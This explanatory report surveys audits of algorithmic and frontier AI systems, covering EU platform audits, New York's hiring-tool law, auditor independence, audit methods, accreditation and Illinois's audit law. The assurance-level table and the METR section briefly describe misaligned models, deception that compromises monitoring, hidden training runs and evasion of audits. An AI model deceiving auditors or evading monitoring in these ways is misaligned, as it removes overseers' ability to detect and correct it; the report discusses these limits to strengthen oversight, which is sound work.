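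The act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling users. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version of this setting did not stay on, but EY did not raise the problem. Although auditors had a legal right to examine recommender systems, EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements elsewhere.

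Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors assessed the same duties inconsistently. They trace the weak technical testing to methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers to confirm that a control exists. A recommender system behaves differently for each user, so they want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite research on accounts that had never posted a comment, in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed that these were false.

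Auditors also withheld conclusions on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, including 14 provisions for Facebook. They argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act, and Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. FTI Consulting, which audited X, did reach conclusions on such duties, some of them negative. X rejected its recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, and then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but X replaced a critical auditor with one whose industry group had advised against giving conclusions on the disputed points.

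In the second round of audits, 79% of conclusions on individual duties were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. These figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services. KPMG, which carries out these audits itself, calls this steady improvement. Companies may well have improved, but the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the percentages for the other conclusions add up to 100%. Four services were also new to the audits, and X, which had a new auditor, received no negative conclusions on individual duties.

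In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, so auditors were willing to find fault with the platforms that paid them. They did so most often where the duty was specific. In 43% of reports, the auditor gave a negative conclusion on the rule that a platform must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In the first round, only X received a negative conclusion on the much vaguer duty to manage systemic risks. Auditors may find it easier to fail a client when the law states clearly what the client had to do.

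When Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the 2026 reports on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, some were still unpublished. FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would endanger privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Auditors can only recommend changes, while the Commission can impose penalties. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency duties.

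The audits will soon cover a general-purpose AI product. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and ChatGPT must comply by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the Commission's rules, the first audit report should be ready by about the end of 2027. It will assess ChatGPT against the duties in the Digital Services Act, which is separate from the newer audit laws for frontier AI developers.

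### Which recommendations the laws tested

Both laws made audits compulsory, but neither set the clear standards that the paper's first recommendation also called for. New York's law prescribed a formula but left auditors much choice over the data. The EU's law set rules for access and procedure but left auditors to work out what many of the duties meant, and they often adopted the platform's own interpretation. Neither law is therefore evidence of how a mandate with clear standards would work.

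The law was a fairer test of disclosure. Researchers discovered the random test data, the missing applicants and the borrowed definitions only because companies had to publish their reports. Job seekers benefited much less because the reports were hard to find and understand. New York also required employers to notify the people affected, but employers can do this by email or post, so the 13 notices found online are a minimum. A candidate who receives a notice can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

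The EU's law came closer than New York's to the study's recommendation on real-world harm, because it requires platforms to assess the risks their services create. But auditors mostly checked whether platforms had followed a process for assessing those risks. New York's audits measure only selection and scoring rates, and the law there requires no record of harm to applicants.

The last two recommendations remain untested. Article 37 requires auditors to list any third parties they consulted but does not require them to consult the people at risk, and New York's audits can consist entirely of statistics. Neither law set up a body to accredit auditors, so employers and platforms judge for themselves whether the auditors they hire are competent.

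## Attempts to build an independent audit profession

Under both New York's law and the EU's, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This can influence the auditor even when the fee does not depend on the result, because an auditor who fails a client may lose next year's contract. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) warn of "opinion shopping", the financial term for searching for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. Little stopped New York's auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and a firm that adopted stricter independence rules than the law required risked losing business. All six authors worked for BABL AI, which sells these audits, so they were describing a pressure on their own firm.

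### Choosing and paying the auditor

Industries with a longer history of audits offer better evidence on this conflict than AI does. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government instead of by the firm they were inspecting. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The trial is the most persuasive of these studies, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the more honest auditors ended up in one group.

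Selling other services to the same client makes the conflict worse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. The evidence for requiring companies to change auditors regularly is more mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but has to learn the business. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective, and none of these studies concerned AI.

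*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, takes most of its safeguards from finance. A lead auditor could not hold shares in the developer being audited, and the rest of the team would have to disclose any they held. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue. People moving between developers and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would guarantee every auditor a minimum of access and independence, making it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who accepted less.

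These rules are hard to apply in such a small field. The paper estimates that specialist safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. Other professions often limit one client's share of a firm's annual fees to 10% or 15%, but an auditor with only a handful of possible clients could easily exceed that, so the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit. It also suggests letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts.

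The alternative is to stop the auditee from paying the auditor directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes sectors as possible payers. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they have much less reason to pay for investigating harms their policies exclude. The authors found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and recommended none of them, though they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits.

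Changing who pays for an audit would not be enough if the auditee still chose the auditor. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or an accreditation body could choose instead, which would remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient more directly than disclosure rules can.

### Auditing against fixed criteria

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules and gives an opinion in one of four standard forms. Lam and colleagues adapt this method to algorithms in what they call a "criterion audit". The auditor first turns a law or standard into a list of conditions that evidence can show to be met or unmet. The audit then has five steps:

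1. The auditor learns how the system works and which parts of it the law covers.
2. The auditee submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial view.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion and an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed.

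For Local Law 144, the criteria cover the calculation of impact ratios, the company's governance and its assessment of risks. The company must show, for instance, that someone is accountable for the risk of bias and has enough influence to change the product. The law requires only the statistics, so an employer could comply with it and still fail this audit.

In this version of the method, the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who ran the tests would be judging their own work, and that checking is more practical for companies with hundreds of algorithms. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The first audits under the Digital Services Act relied heavily on documents and interviews, which supports that concession.

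AI auditors also have few agreed criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the August 2026 review that found that the auditor's role was often unspecified, reports that fewer than 5% of the 58 documents it covered referred to an established standard or certification. The documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 different qualities to assess. Nearly two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the researchers searched for the documents in November 2024, so the review describes the research literature of that time better than current auditing practice.

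An audit profession would need training as well as standards, because auditors can disagree about how to apply agreed criteria. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more consistent. Very detailed rules may lead auditors to tick boxes and stop using their judgement.

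### What an auditor needs to see

More than half of the second-party auditors in the 2021 survey lacked access they needed. How much access an auditor needs depends on what they want to conclude. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at least have "black-box" access, which means they can send the system queries of their choice and record its answers. With this access, the company can keep its code secret, and the auditor can use the same test on different systems or repeat it after an update.

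Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor presumes, for example, that the system breaks a rule, then asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption. As in court, the choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof.

Suppose the presumption is that a model gives a dangerous answer to at least a share *p* of a certain kind of request. If the auditor sends *n* randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers, the probability of such a clean result is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reject the presumption at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs

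(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If a model fails on one request in 1,000, an auditor needs to send 2,995 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in a million, the auditor needs about three million. The result holds only if the random requests resemble those the model will receive in use, and a determined attacker does not choose requests at random. Cen and Alur add that black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

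*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They do not measure safety, so auditors working at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Query access to several versions of one system, with the option of turning off safety filters, and some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
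| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
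| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer may have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with few safeguards. Thieves who stole a model from a poorly protected server could also run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

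The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Audits at the two lower levels can expose carelessness, but they largely depend on the company not trying to deceive the auditor. This is a serious limit if a company has a strong commercial reason to hide a problem.

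Companies can give auditors access and still protect their secrets. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The US standards agency NIST already tests facial recognition software through an interface that protects the companies' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

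### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already reviewed a sabotage risk report written by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts that review among the first audits at AAL-1, though three of the paper's contributors work for METR.

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

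METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot examine those examples and have to trust METR's reading of them.

A pass or fail verdict would have hidden most of this, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found much of the support for it inadequate. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the finding could become outdated as soon as Anthropic builds a more capable one. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

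Developers take part in most such reviews voluntarily, so an evaluator that criticises a developer may worry about losing access to its next model. METR published serious criticism anyway, but one critical review does not show how often other evaluators soften their findings or keep them private.

### The case for accreditation and the case against

Respondents to the 2021 survey gave accreditation a low priority, but it is common in other industries. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, for everything from organic food to company accounts. In six, the auditee chooses and pays an outside auditor, and all six require accreditation. This shows that regulators rarely leave such auditors unsupervised, though it does not prove that accreditation improves their work.

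The evidence for inspecting auditors after they qualify is better than the evidence for licensing them. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. One study found that its inspections improved audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Several studies of state licensing found that changes to accountants' requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation, partly because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and demand for AI audits is likely to grow.

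They also propose an oversight board, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would set standards, discipline auditors and decide whether they may sell other services to their clients. It could also vet auditors before companies gave them access. A register would hold the results of every audit, at least in summary, so that companies could not hide unfavorable results.

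*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards that need government approval and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The nonprofit could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to limit the industry's influence. A separate accreditation programme would cover basic skills and offer specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity.

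Accreditation could also shut out independent investigators, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues had warned. Raji and colleagues would open certification to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, because academics alone might choose questions for their novelty and neglect what matters to the people affected. The accreditation programme in *Frontier AI Auditing* would let unaccredited people take part in audits, but only in limited roles in which they could contribute expertise but would have little say over what the audit investigated.

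Neither arrangement is much help to a journalist who wants to investigate a company without its cooperation. Lam and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work with formal access to the system, which excludes such investigations. That definition would do little harm if lawmakers used it only to decide who may carry out legally required audits, but much more if they also used it to decide whom to protect from lawsuits. An accreditation scheme could avoid this by controlling who gets privileged access while leaving everyone free to test systems from outside and publish the results.

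### What Illinois requires

Illinois has gone furthest in turning these proposals into law. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits.

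The audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. One section of the act requires each developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish reports on new models. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this section, but not with duties in other sections, such as reporting safety incidents to the state. The act defines catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

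The act calls the auditor a "third party", but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit in the 2022 study's terms. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The audit section sets no cooling-off period or limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client. The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also work for the developer as a consultant.

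The law gives auditors much stronger access rights than New York City's does. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, so they may know less than the auditor about the problems they are supposed to police.

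The auditing standards are the weakest part of the law. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has agreed on few that are specific to AI. The developer also sets the risk thresholds in its own framework. An auditor could therefore find that a developer fully complies with a framework that tolerates too much risk, much as platform auditors in the EU accepted the platforms' own definitions.

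The law also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but the audit section does not name a body to judge this. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local radio station's report, says that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications after several parties raised concerns, including Anthropic, which could itself be audited under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's civil penalties, which reach $3 million per violation. Such a penalty may be enough to make a company commission an audit, but it is small for a frontier developer deciding whether to delay a profitable model.

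The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside assessment, but Avani Desai has criticised it for not defining who qualifies. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could benefit from a definition that favoured established providers. Accountants are also competing for a role, and already write most of the audits under the Digital Services Act. In October 2026 their US professional institute, the AICPA, and the company AIUC had their own certification offering.
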